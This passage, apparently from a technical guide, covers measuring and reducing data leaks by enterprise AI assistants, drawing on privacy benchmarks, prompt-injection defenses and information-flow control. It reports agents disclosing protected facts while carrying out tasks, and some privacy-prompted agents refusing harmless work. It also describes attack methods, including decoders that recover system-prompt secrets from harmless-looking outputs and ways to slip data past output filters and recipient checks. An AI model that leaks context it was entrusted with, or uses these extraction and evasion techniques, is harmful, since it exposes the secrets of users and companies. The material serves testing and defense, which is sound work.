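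Some leaks depend on what the model chooses to include. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to write to Northgate about a late delivery, and the message includes internal cost figures from a colleague's meeting notes. Priya is allowed to read the notes, the assistant is allowed to use them, and the message goes to the right customer. No program has malfunctioned, but Northgate should not receive those figures.

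| Case | What failed | Role of the model | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's labelled emails | Code that should have excluded them | Affected only what the summary contained | Microsoft |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | A library's handling of cancelled requests | None | OpenAI and the library's maintainers |
| Shared Claude conversations | Web settings, and users' understanding of links | None | Anthropic, while users can withdraw their links |
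| ChatGPT's search queries | Probably the step that turns prompts into queries | Unclear | OpenAI |
| 302.ai's logs | Storage without a password | None | The service's operator |
| Whisper Leak | Visible sizes and timings | Its tokens create the pattern | The provider, by changing how it sends them |
| Cost figures sent to Northgate | The choice of what to include | Decisive | The developer in part, and the model's maker |

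A company that finds a software fault in its own assistant can fix the code and keep the failing test to catch the fault if it returns. If the fault is in a hosted product, the company has to wait for the provider to fix it. Copilot's customers had written the right DLP rule, but they had no way to make Copilot enforce it. They could only report the failure and, if the risk was serious enough, stop using Copilot with the affected mail.

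The developer has no faulty code to correct in the case of the cost figures. It can instruct the model to leave such details out, and the model's maker can train the model to be more careful, but both changes only make the leak rarer. Keeping the meeting notes out of the context window when the assistant writes to customers is more reliable, but it makes the messages less informative.

A leak that happens only occasionally may still come from a fault outside the model. The 2023 cache fault depended on chance, and retraining the model would not have fixed it.

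## Testing for leaks under ordinary requests

The company assistant put internal cost figures into a message to Northgate even though no program had malfunctioned. The disclosure was in the text the model generated, and that text might be different next time. To measure how often the model discloses protected content, a tester has to give it many ordinary tasks while it has access to such content and count the disclosures.

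### Designing the test

The tester starts with a task that staff actually give the assistant, such as writing to Northgate's buyer about a late delivery, and plants invented facts in the documents the assistant will read. The message needs to include some of these facts, such as the new delivery date, but must not reveal others, such as the internal cost of the order or the name of the colleague whose illness caused the delay. Both should be in the same document, because a model can too easily avoid a separate file of secrets. The request must not ask for the protected facts or tell the assistant to ignore a rule.

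The tester then runs the task and saves everything the system produced, including messages, tool calls, search queries, reasoning text and anything it stored for later. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users at once, checks the private and shared memory stores as well as the output. An agent can also reveal a fact through what it clicks on. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, SPILLAGE, that found such disclosures in clicks, scrolling and navigation.

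Each run needs two scores, one for the forbidden facts that leaked and one for the needed facts the message conveyed. With only the first score, an assistant that sends the buyer a blank message would rank top because it leaks nothing. The tester should also run the task with the protected facts removed. Models often invent excuses for late deliveries, so if "illness" appears in a quarter of these control messages, finding the word in the real test is weak evidence of a leak.

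In a company, the content's owner can say which facts are forbidden. Researchers building a benchmark have no owner to ask, so some have a language model label each fact from several points of view, from strict to relaxed about privacy, and keep only the facts on which all the labels agree. Their scores therefore cover only clear violations.

### Three ways to score the output

The simplest scorer is a program that searches the output for the exact text of each planted fact. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and works well for card numbers. It misses paraphrases, such as an 18% discount described as "just under a fifth", and translations. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), most models reasoned in English and sometimes reproduced German, French or Italian records in translation.

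A second language model can judge whether the output reveals a protected fact by paraphrasing it. Such judges make mistakes, so it helps if their findings are easy to check. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the judge to name the leaked value, where it went, and the step at which it leaked.

Even a good judge is unreliable when leaks are rare. Suppose 0.1% of runs leak, and the judge catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. In 100,000 runs, it flags 95 of the 100 leaks and 999 clean runs. The reported leak rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags are false. A person has to read the flagged runs, and also a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many leaks the judge missed.

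The third scorer is a decoder, a small model trained to work out from the output what was in the context. It can use signs that no reader would notice, such as the length of an answer or the choice of words. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) compares a decoder with a judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages for an invented user with a random selection of that user's memories in its context, and each scorer had to say whether a given memory was there. With both at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the decoder detected 14.0% of the memories and the judge 8.2%. In one example, the decoder detected a memory about reading two books on adoption from an email about productivity at work that never mentioned the books.

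Both scorers missed most of the memories at that setting, and the experiment used a single profile. The decoder shows that a memory influenced the output, but that influence is a disclosure only if some recipient could realistically detect it.

| Scorer | Good at finding | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Numbers, names and random markers | Paraphrases, hints and translations | Almost none |
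| Model as judge | Facts stated in other words | Anything a reader could not notice | Errors that people must check |
| Trained decoder | Statistical traces of a secret | Traces unlike those in its training data | Thousands of sample outputs from each model |

Exact matching plus a judge is a sensible choice for most companies. A decoder is worth the effort when the context contains a short, valuable secret and strangers can send the system many requests.

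### From questions about privacy to agents at work

In early tests, researchers asked models what they would reveal. ConfAIde, a benchmark that Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues first published in 2023, used contextual integrity to test whether models recognize when they may share a secret. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens, from 2024, turned short privacy scenarios into records of an agent using tools. According to Shim and colleagues, it showed that models can recognize a privacy norm and still break it when they act.

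*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and the software-development platform GitLab. In each of 246 tasks, the agent received an instruction and a chat, email thread or note that contained both useful and irrelevant private facts. One agent had to comment on a colleague's proposed code change, using a conversation that also mentioned somebody's upcoming absence. It approved the change and mentioned the absence in its public comment. In the default setup, the GPT and Llama agents leaked in 12% to 46% of tasks.

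Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked each model directly whether sharing the private fact would be acceptable. They conclude that such questions make models look more careful than they are, but the table supporting this conclusion appears to list task-success rates where the agents' privacy scores should be. The comparison is more mixed in the paper's main results.

| Model | Judged or kept private when asked | Kept private when acting |
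|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 74.8% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 88.2% |

The two GPT-4o models did much worse when carrying out tasks than when answering questions about privacy, while the Llama models did better. A model's answers about privacy are therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in practice, since they can make it look either better or worse than it is.

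Agents tended to leak more when they had to write longer text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A system prompt with privacy instructions and worked examples raised every agent's privacy score, to between 82% and 94%, but it also made all the agents slightly worse at their tasks, and some refused to write harmless comments.

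These models are now old, but the finding about long text still applies. It suggests that a tester should use more runs on drafted messages and reports than on lookups.

### Memory and repeated use

Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested what happens when the same stored facts are used for many purposes. They invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, covering health, money, legal trouble and relationships, and had models write messages for tasks such as applying for a loan. A fact that one recipient needed was often improper to share with another.

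Their measure counts a fact as violated if the model ever reveals it in a task that should have left it out:

$$V = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\; \max_{t,\,i}\; R(y_{t,i},\, a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of facts that at least one task should leave out, $y_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th response to a task $t$ that should leave out fact $a$, and $R$ is 1 if the response reveals the fact and 0 otherwise. With five responses per task, the rates ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o also conveyed the smallest share of the necessary facts, 44%, compared with 58% for Qwen-3.

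One trial per task is not enough. GPT-5's leak rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the model wrote each message five times, because it leaked different facts on different attempts. This measure can only rise with use, for the same reason that repeated attacks eventually succeed. It still describes a real person's position fairly well, since nobody can take back a fact once an assistant has disclosed it.

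GPT-5 usually chose the right subject but made mistakes about which details to include. When writing to a financial aid office, it gave 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those the office did not need. A test in which the only planted secret is obviously irrelevant, such as a diagnosis in a letter about money, will miss this kind of error.

Training can improve or worsen a model's results on these tests. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model violated privacy on about 26% of facts after 48 tasks, but on under 5% after training designed for contextual privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. A company should therefore repeat its leak tests after any change to the model, even one unrelated to privacy.

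The format of the memory may matter too. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that earlier tests gave models their memories as a flat list. A product that groups memories by subject could behave differently.

### Recent agents

Two benchmarks from 2026 more closely resemble the company assistant's situation. *CI-Work* simulates office work in which an agent's search results contain both essential content it must pass on and sensitive content it must withhold. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and models that were better at the tasks often had more violations.

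Guo and colleagues tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asked GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, and the agent included a background-check record that the manager should not have seen. The table gives results for five of the twelve agents. Each agent combines a model with an agent framework, the software that runs the model's tool calls.

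| Model and framework | Task success | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These are not everyday leak rates, because Guo and colleagues selected tasks that had already caused leaks. They first had a model rewrite the instructions to create more opportunities for leaking, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could follow without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, had leaked. The failures are still real, because the instructions never asked for protected facts.

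The comparisons within the table are more informative. Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points lower in one framework than in another, so a result for a model doesn't carry over to every product built on it. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked repeatedly on some tasks and rarely or never on others. If each run had leaked independently with probability 32.5%, the agent would have leaked at least once on about 86% of tasks, but it did so on only 46.0%.

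As in the injection tests with passwords, the leak rate depended heavily on the type of data. Averaged over the twelve agents, it was 17.1% for credit-card details and 29.4% for US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences.

### Reasoning text

A test of the final answer doesn't check the steps a reasoning model writes before it. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, gave open models an invented user's profile and asked, for example, whether to share the user's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders such as "<name>" in their reasoning instead of private data. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in fewer than 2% of cases, and the eighth in about 5%. Real private data appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model.

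Leaks in the reasoning usually occurred when the model recalled the protected fact. For example, when asked about the user's age, the model wrote it in its reasoning and then considered whether to share it. Leaks in the answers more often occurred because the model misjudged what the situation called for, so fixing one kind of leak may do little to prevent the other.

The models did not always keep their reasoning separate from their answers. On average, 5.55% of answers contained stray reasoning, and for one model the figure was 26.4%. Green and colleagues detected this by looking for typical opening words such as "Okay", so the figures include misplaced reasoning whether or not it contained private data.

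When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the answers' privacy score improved by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 points. Replacing the private data with placeholders before the model wrote its answer improved privacy by 3 points on average but reduced usefulness by 8 points.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* found the same pattern with other people's records. Protected data appeared only in the reasoning in 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model. With reasoning on, 42% of Qwen3 8B's answers leaked protected data, compared with 55% with reasoning off, but 65% of its replies leaked it in the reasoning, the answer or both. The study used hostile prompts, so these rates don't apply to normal use, but they show how much scoring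 only the answers can understate exposure.

### Secrets that shape a harmless answer

Fairoze and colleagues asked whether a secret can affect an answer that never mentions it. Suppose the company assistant's system prompt contains a two-digit door code and an instruction to keep it private, and somebody asks for 20 random two-digit numbers. If the model avoids the code, the code's absence from the list is a clue to what it is.

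Suppose, for simplicity, that the model picks every number except the code equally often. After ten such lists, or 200 numbers, any other value has about a 13% chance of being absent too. The observer can expect about 13 wrong candidates alongside the right one, down from 99. After 1,000 numbers, the code will almost certainly be the only value missing.

Real models have favourite numbers, so an observer must first learn how the particular model behaves. Fairoze and colleagues describe the attack as a game:

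1. A challenger chooses a model and a context $c$, which the attacker cannot see.
2. The attacker sends $k$ prompts from a permitted set and reads the responses.
3. The attacker guesses whether some statement about the context is true, such as "the code begins with 4".

Before the game, the attacker puts invented secrets into the same public model and records how its responses change. From these the attacker estimates $P(r \mid p, b)$, the probability of response $r$ to prompt $p$ when the statement is true ($b = 1$) or false ($b = 0$). The best guess is the value that makes the observed responses most likely:

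$$b' = \arg\max_{b \in \{0,1\}} \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(r_i \mid p_i, b)$$

For a numeric code, the decoder chooses among ten values for each digit. The attacker sees only text, never the model's internal probabilities.

Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models, listed below. Each had a random secret in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The 18 test prompts included requests for number lists, recipes, quizzes and short stories. For each model and secret length, the researchers used 1,000 secrets and collected ten responses to each prompt per secret. They trained decoders separately for each model and tested them on responses held back from training.

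For two-digit secrets, the best decoders recovered the whole number every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered it in 82% of cases from Opus and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries. For eight-digit secrets, they recovered at most 41% of the individual digits. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing that the decoders could use when secrets had four or more digits.

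The two-digit result was slightly easier to achieve than it sounds, because every test value had also appeared in the decoder's training data. An attacker can also train a decoder on every value, since there are only 100 two-digit numbers. Only 5 of the 98 four-digit test values had appeared in training, so the four-digit result required the decoder to generalize.

#### Channel entropy

Fairoze and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty a decoder leaves, which they call channel entropy. If $q_i(s_i)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the correct digit in position $i$ of secret $s$, and $S$ is the set of test secrets, then

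$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \log_2 q_i(s_i)$$

A decoder that has learned nothing gives each digit a probability of one in ten. This is an entropy of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit secret, so 6.64 means no leakage and 0 means complete leakage. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to the uncertainty among $2^H$ equally likely numbers.

| Model | Channel entropy, two digits | Equivalent number of candidates |
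|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 bits | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 bits | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 bits | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 bits | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 bits | 37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 bits | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 bits | 98 |

The eighth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also leaked. Opus can have an entropy of 2.06 bits and still leak every secret, because a decoder can rank the right number first while still giving other numbers some probability. At the other end of the scale, a result near 6.64 bits shows only that these decoders found no leak, and a better decoder might find one.

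#### How ordinary the requests were

The prompts contained no tricks, so a filter would have no reason to block them, but someone who sends them to recover a secret is not making an ordinary request. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended and multi-turn prompts leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The 82% result relied on a series of prompts in which the attacker asked for numbers beginning with the digits recovered so far. With fixed prompts, the figure for Opus was 44%.

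Fairoze and colleagues provide better evidence about normal use in a further experiment, which gave models a one-digit secret and 178 prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot. The researchers deleted every digit from the responses so that a decoder could not read or count numbers. One decoder still identified Opus's secret 61.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. All six models leaked to a statistically significant degree, and the decoders' accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the labels. Responses to ordinary requests can therefore reveal information about a secret, but so far researchers have shown this only for secrets with ten possible values.

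#### Longer instructions, more leakage

Telling the model more forcefully to keep the secret often made the secret easier to recover. The next table gives the share of digits a decoder got right for two-digit secrets under three instructions. Random guessing would get 10% right.

| Model | One short sentence | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 43% | 64% |
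| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 42% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 70% | 68% |

The likely mechanism is suppression. A stern instruction makes the model avoid the protected number more consistently, and the decoder infers the number from its absence. When Fairoze and colleagues put other numbers of the same length into the context, the decoders recovered the protected number but did no better than chance on the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely under every wording, which fits its flat results.

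They trained each decoder only on the standard instruction, and each percentage is based on ten held-out secrets. Opus's 5% may therefore be low partly because the decoder was trained on a different instruction, and a decoder trained on the short instruction might do better. Even so, a developer has no reason to expect a longer secrecy clause to help against this attack.

#### When the attack applies

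The attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The deployment must also designate a particular value as secret, since a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no specific number to avoid. A PIN in a system prompt is therefore a better target than the salary spreadsheet in the shared files. For some models, the designation can be fairly loose. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked a PIN that was one line in a memory file marked confidential as a whole.

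Training a decoder is affordable. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost of collecting the full set of two-digit samples at about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of the four-digit attack on Opus at about $5,000. The attacker pays once and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on that model.

The same paper reports recovering complete Social Security numbers from a simulated personal assistant in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That experiment used prompt injection, so it is not evidence about ordinary requests.

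### Memorised training text

A model can also disclose text it memorised in training. Folder permissions can't prevent this because the text never passes through a search or a tool.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave popular chatbots harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and looked for the resulting text on the internet (*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, 2024). Up to 15% of the output overlapped with online snippets of at least 50 characters, far more than in people's writing for the same tasks. In the worst cases, the whole response already existed online. Better prompts reduced the average overlap but did not eliminate the worst cases.

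Fifty characters is about eight or nine English words, so many of these matches are unprotected stock phrases. The 15% is therefore not a rate of unintended disclosure. To measure that rate, a tester has to compare the output with a list of restricted works and set a longer minimum match length.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues found in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026) that models can reproduce much longer passages. They gave models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Without any jailbreak, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both needed a jailbreak. Claude then reproduced some entire books almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. This establishes that the text is in the models, but few people use a chatbot this way.

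The parties in *The New York Times v. OpenAI* disagree about whether such prompts count as normal use. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and presented examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had "hacked" its products, using tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that often included parts of the articles. It said normal people do not use ChatGPT like this. The Times answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

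The handpicked examples prove that reproduction is possible. OpenAI's objection concerns how often it happens, which a sample of real conversations could settle but those examples can't. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The news publishers wanted the conversations partly to rebut the claim of hacking. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

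The prompts in *GEMA v. OpenAI* were much simpler. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs when asked. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers infringed copyright, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

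Someone who asks for a song's lyrics, like the employee who asked for the assistant's hidden instructions, has no hostile purpose but does want the protected text, so neither request fits neatly into a test of ordinary requests. A tester should count such requests separately from tasks like those Aerni and colleagues used, which did not call for any particular text.

### From a clean test to a year of use

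Before running their decoders, Fairoze and colleagues asked the eight models for the secret directly, 160 times in all, and every model refused. As with a clean injection test, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate $p$ compatible with $n$ clean trials at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance of no failures, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

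For 160 trials, the limit is about 1.9%, but this treats eight different models as one. Each model received only 20 requests (five wordings for each of four secrets), so the limit for any single model is about 14%.

To turn a rate into a number of disclosures, the tester multiplies it by the number of requests. If the company has 1,000 employees who each make four requests on 250 working days, the assistant handles a million requests a year. At a disclosure rate of 0.1%, the expected number is

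$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

That is four disclosures every working day. Yet a test of 160 requests would have about an 85% chance of finding none.

| Trials without a leak | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Disclosures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.9% | 18,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Multiplying the disclosure rate in tests by the number of requests a year gives a valid estimate only if the tests resemble real traffic. A tester who plants a secret in every run measures the disclosure rate only for requests that have protected content in the context. If only one in 50 real requests does, a rate of 0.1% means about 20 disclosures per million requests instead of 1,000. Testers can get that fraction from the system's logs.

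The trials must also cover many different tasks. Agents tend to leak repeatedly on some tasks and rarely on others, so testers learn little about leaks in the rest of the company's work from 3,000 runs of a single task. A better test would run 1,000 different tasks three times each, with the tasks drawn at random from what staff actually ask.

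## Choosing controls for each failure and for both

Tests show the company how often its assistant leaks protected content or follows a stranger's instructions. To lower those rates, the company has to choose controls, and most act on only one of the two failures. For example, an attack detector would have had nothing to flag when Priya saw three salaries, because no text in the context window was hostile. The table compares the main controls on that leak and on the Northgate email.

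| Control | A Northgate email asks for the price list | A faulty search shows Priya three salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Theft is less likely | No effect |
| Marking untrusted text | Less likely with some models | No effect |
| Detecting attacks | Less likely | No effect |
| Checking permissions before retrieval | No effect, because Priya may read the list | Prevents the leak |
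| Redacting figures before the model reads them | Prevents the theft if it covers prices | Prevents the leak if it covers pay |
| Filtering output | Stops plain copies | Stops plain copies, if the filter knows who is asking |
| Removing the sending tool | Prevents the theft if no other channel is open | No effect |
| Information-flow control | Prevents the theft | Prevents the leak, if it also checks answers |

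### Training, marking and detection

A model's maker can train it to rank instructions, so that the developer's text outranks the user's and retrieved text has no authority. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist injection. *AgentDyn* (2026), which presents a benchmark with more changeable tasks and stronger attacks than AgentDojo, reports that attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. The share of tasks completed fell from about 80% on AgentDojo to 53.4% on AgentDyn. The training probably still helped, but the results on one benchmark did not reliably predict those on the other.

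Attackers who adapt to a defense succeed much more often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues whose attacks got past a combination of two training methods with a 100% success rate, and past twelve other defenses with similar ease. Newer models are still improving. Shim and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. If an improvement of that size cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to one in 600, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 63%.

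A company that rents its model can't train it, so in practice this control means choosing a good model and testing each new version. A rise in tool calls unrelated to the user's request is a warning sign. David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early attempts may appear as failed calls.

Marking retrieved text takes less effort. The developer puts the text inside tags, or encodes it so that it looks different from instructions, a technique known as spotlighting. David C reports that Microsoft found such marks make injection harder. But *Kairos* (2026), which tested defenses on AgentDojo with several agent models, found no such gain for one of them. Attacks on that model succeeded 28.3% of the time without a defense and 30.8% with spotlighting, though the small rise may well be chance. The share of ordinary tasks it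 completed fell from 87.0% to 83.8%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, called prompt sandwiching, cut the attack rate to 14.4% with almost no drawback.

Alpay and Alpay explain why marking untrusted text can't guarantee that it won't influence the output. A language model computes each new token by attending to the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the text. A tag adds tokens to the input, but nothing in the calculation forces the weight on the untrusted tokens to zero. A developer can check whether marking works by replaying the same attacks with and without the marks. If the success rates match, the marks had no measurable effect on those attacks.

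A detector is a separate program or model that looks for attacks in incoming text or in the agent's actions. It also blocks some legitimate work. *CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity, tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks.

| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| First guard model | 4 | 13 |
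| Second guard model | 2 | 22 |

A fixed list of text patterns did even better, stopping all 64 attacks. This is unsurprising because the test had only two kinds of attack. But with the list, the agent finished only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without it. David C advises against relying on lists of known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. A detector can still be useful because it stops careless attacks and raises alerts. It is failing if staff complain that legitimate emails have disappeared, or if no alert appears when a tester plants a new attack.

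### Limiting what the assistant can reach

To prevent the salary leak, the search software needs to check who is asking and leave out anything that person isn't allowed to read before any text reaches the model. If no copy of a secret remains in the context, the model can output it only by guessing, and a guess at a random eight-digit code has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

A permission check fails when the permissions are wrong or out of date. If someone saves the salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, the check will let Priya's search return it. An index that copies permissions overnight will also keep returning a file to her for some hours after she loses access. The company can detect both faults by planting a dummy record and searching the logs for its name in the model's context for any user who should not have access to it.

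Separating tenants does the same for different customers of one service. Keeping everyone's records in one index and filtering by customer is cheaper than running separate indexes, but a single query without the filter exposes every customer's records. Separate indexes limit the damage from such a mistake. The separation must also cover caches, logs and helper services, as the shared service behind ChatGPT's containers showed.

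Redaction removes the sensitive part of a document and keeps the rest. The software might replace each salary with a placeholder, let the model draft a letter using the placeholder, and put the real figure back afterwards. The model then can't compare salaries or notice that one is wrong. Redaction software also misses some sensitive facts, particularly in free text such as "she earns twice what I do", so a tester should plant sensitive facts and check whether any remain after redaction.

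Short retention limits how much any leak can expose. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days instead of two years, someone who finds the storage unsecured gets about 4% as many conversations. Short retention also makes incidents harder to investigate, because investigators need old logs to replay them. The control has failed if any store, including backups and the assistant's memory, contains an item older than the limit.

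OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, with a separate check at the system they act on. It also warns that approving an outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's earlier read of sensitive content, which may still escape by another permitted path. Access limits therefore matter even where a person reviews every email.

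Another rule reduces both failures: a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. David C passes on this suggestion from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, while the assistant reads the Northgate email, it could do only what the Northgate employee could do, so it could not open the price list. But Priya often wants the assistant to use the email and the list together, for example to check a price Northgate quotes.

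### Filtering what leaves

An output filter searches answers, messages and tool calls for protected content. Like the exact-match scorers that testers use, it catches card numbers but misses paraphrases and hints. An attacker can also evade the filter by encoding the content or splitting it between messages.

Shim and colleagues tested a filter that used a language model to judge each outgoing flow of information. They turned off its screening of incoming data, so the results cover only the output filter. Agents with the filter completed only 25.1% of ordinary tasks and leaked between 54% and 64% of the protected facts under three new attacks, none of which used prompt injection. In one, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone and asks the agent to delete the wrong entries. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but it reveals the true facts by leaving them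 on the page.

A filter on recipients can also fail because it checks the wrong fields. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check that looked for addresses in fields with names such as "recipient", "to" and "email". AgentDojo's email tool keeps its addresses in "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", none of which were on the list. The full defense let through three attacks in 576 banking tests, but none of them used this gap, so the score did not reflect it. A better rule rejects any tool call with a field the check doesn't recognise.

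Filters can also fail to run, as Copilot's DLP rule did for two mail folders. OWASP advises treating hidden instructions as discoverable, so it is better to keep passwords out of them than to rely on a filter to catch the passwords.

### Removing a capability

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data by indirect injection, so Willison advises users who combine their own tools to avoid having all three at once. He notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the external communication. Someone who mixes tools from different sources has no vendor to do this, and there are almost limitless ways to send data out.

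Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than the external communication in Willison's trifecta. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete company files has A, B and C even if it can't send anything, so the Rule of Two also covers some attacks on integrity.

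The company assistant has all three properties, and there are three ways to bring it within the rule. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A but makes it useless for Northgate's email. It could handle outside email without access to company files, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to approved recipients, or only after Priya has read the draft, which restricts C. Meta adds that an agent can change configuration during a session. For example, it can research a topic on the web and then switch permanently to internal files, if it loses external communication when it switches.

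AgentDojo's tool filter automates the same idea. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model removes the tools it predicts the task won't need. In the banking tests of *The Same Zero*, this stopped all 576 attacks, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. In another test, described below, 20 attacks got through the same filter, because the attacker may want a tool that the user's task also needs.

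Neither rule prevents much accidental disclosure. The search that showed Priya three salaries required only access to private data. The message that gave Northgate internal cost figures required that access and a sending tool, a combination that both rules permit. A cache that returns another user's details or a search engine that lists a shared conversation is outside the agent. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

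### Calculating labels

Information-flow control lets the assistant keep its capabilities but restricts how it can combine them. The software labels every item with a trust level and the set of people who may read it. When items are in the same context window, the software combines their labels, and it checks the combined label against a rule before each tool call.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the calculation. Let $S$ be the set of permitted readers and let $t$ be either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). Then

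$$(t_1, S_1) \sqcup (t_2, S_2) = (t_1 \sqcup t_2,\; S_1 \cap S_2)$$

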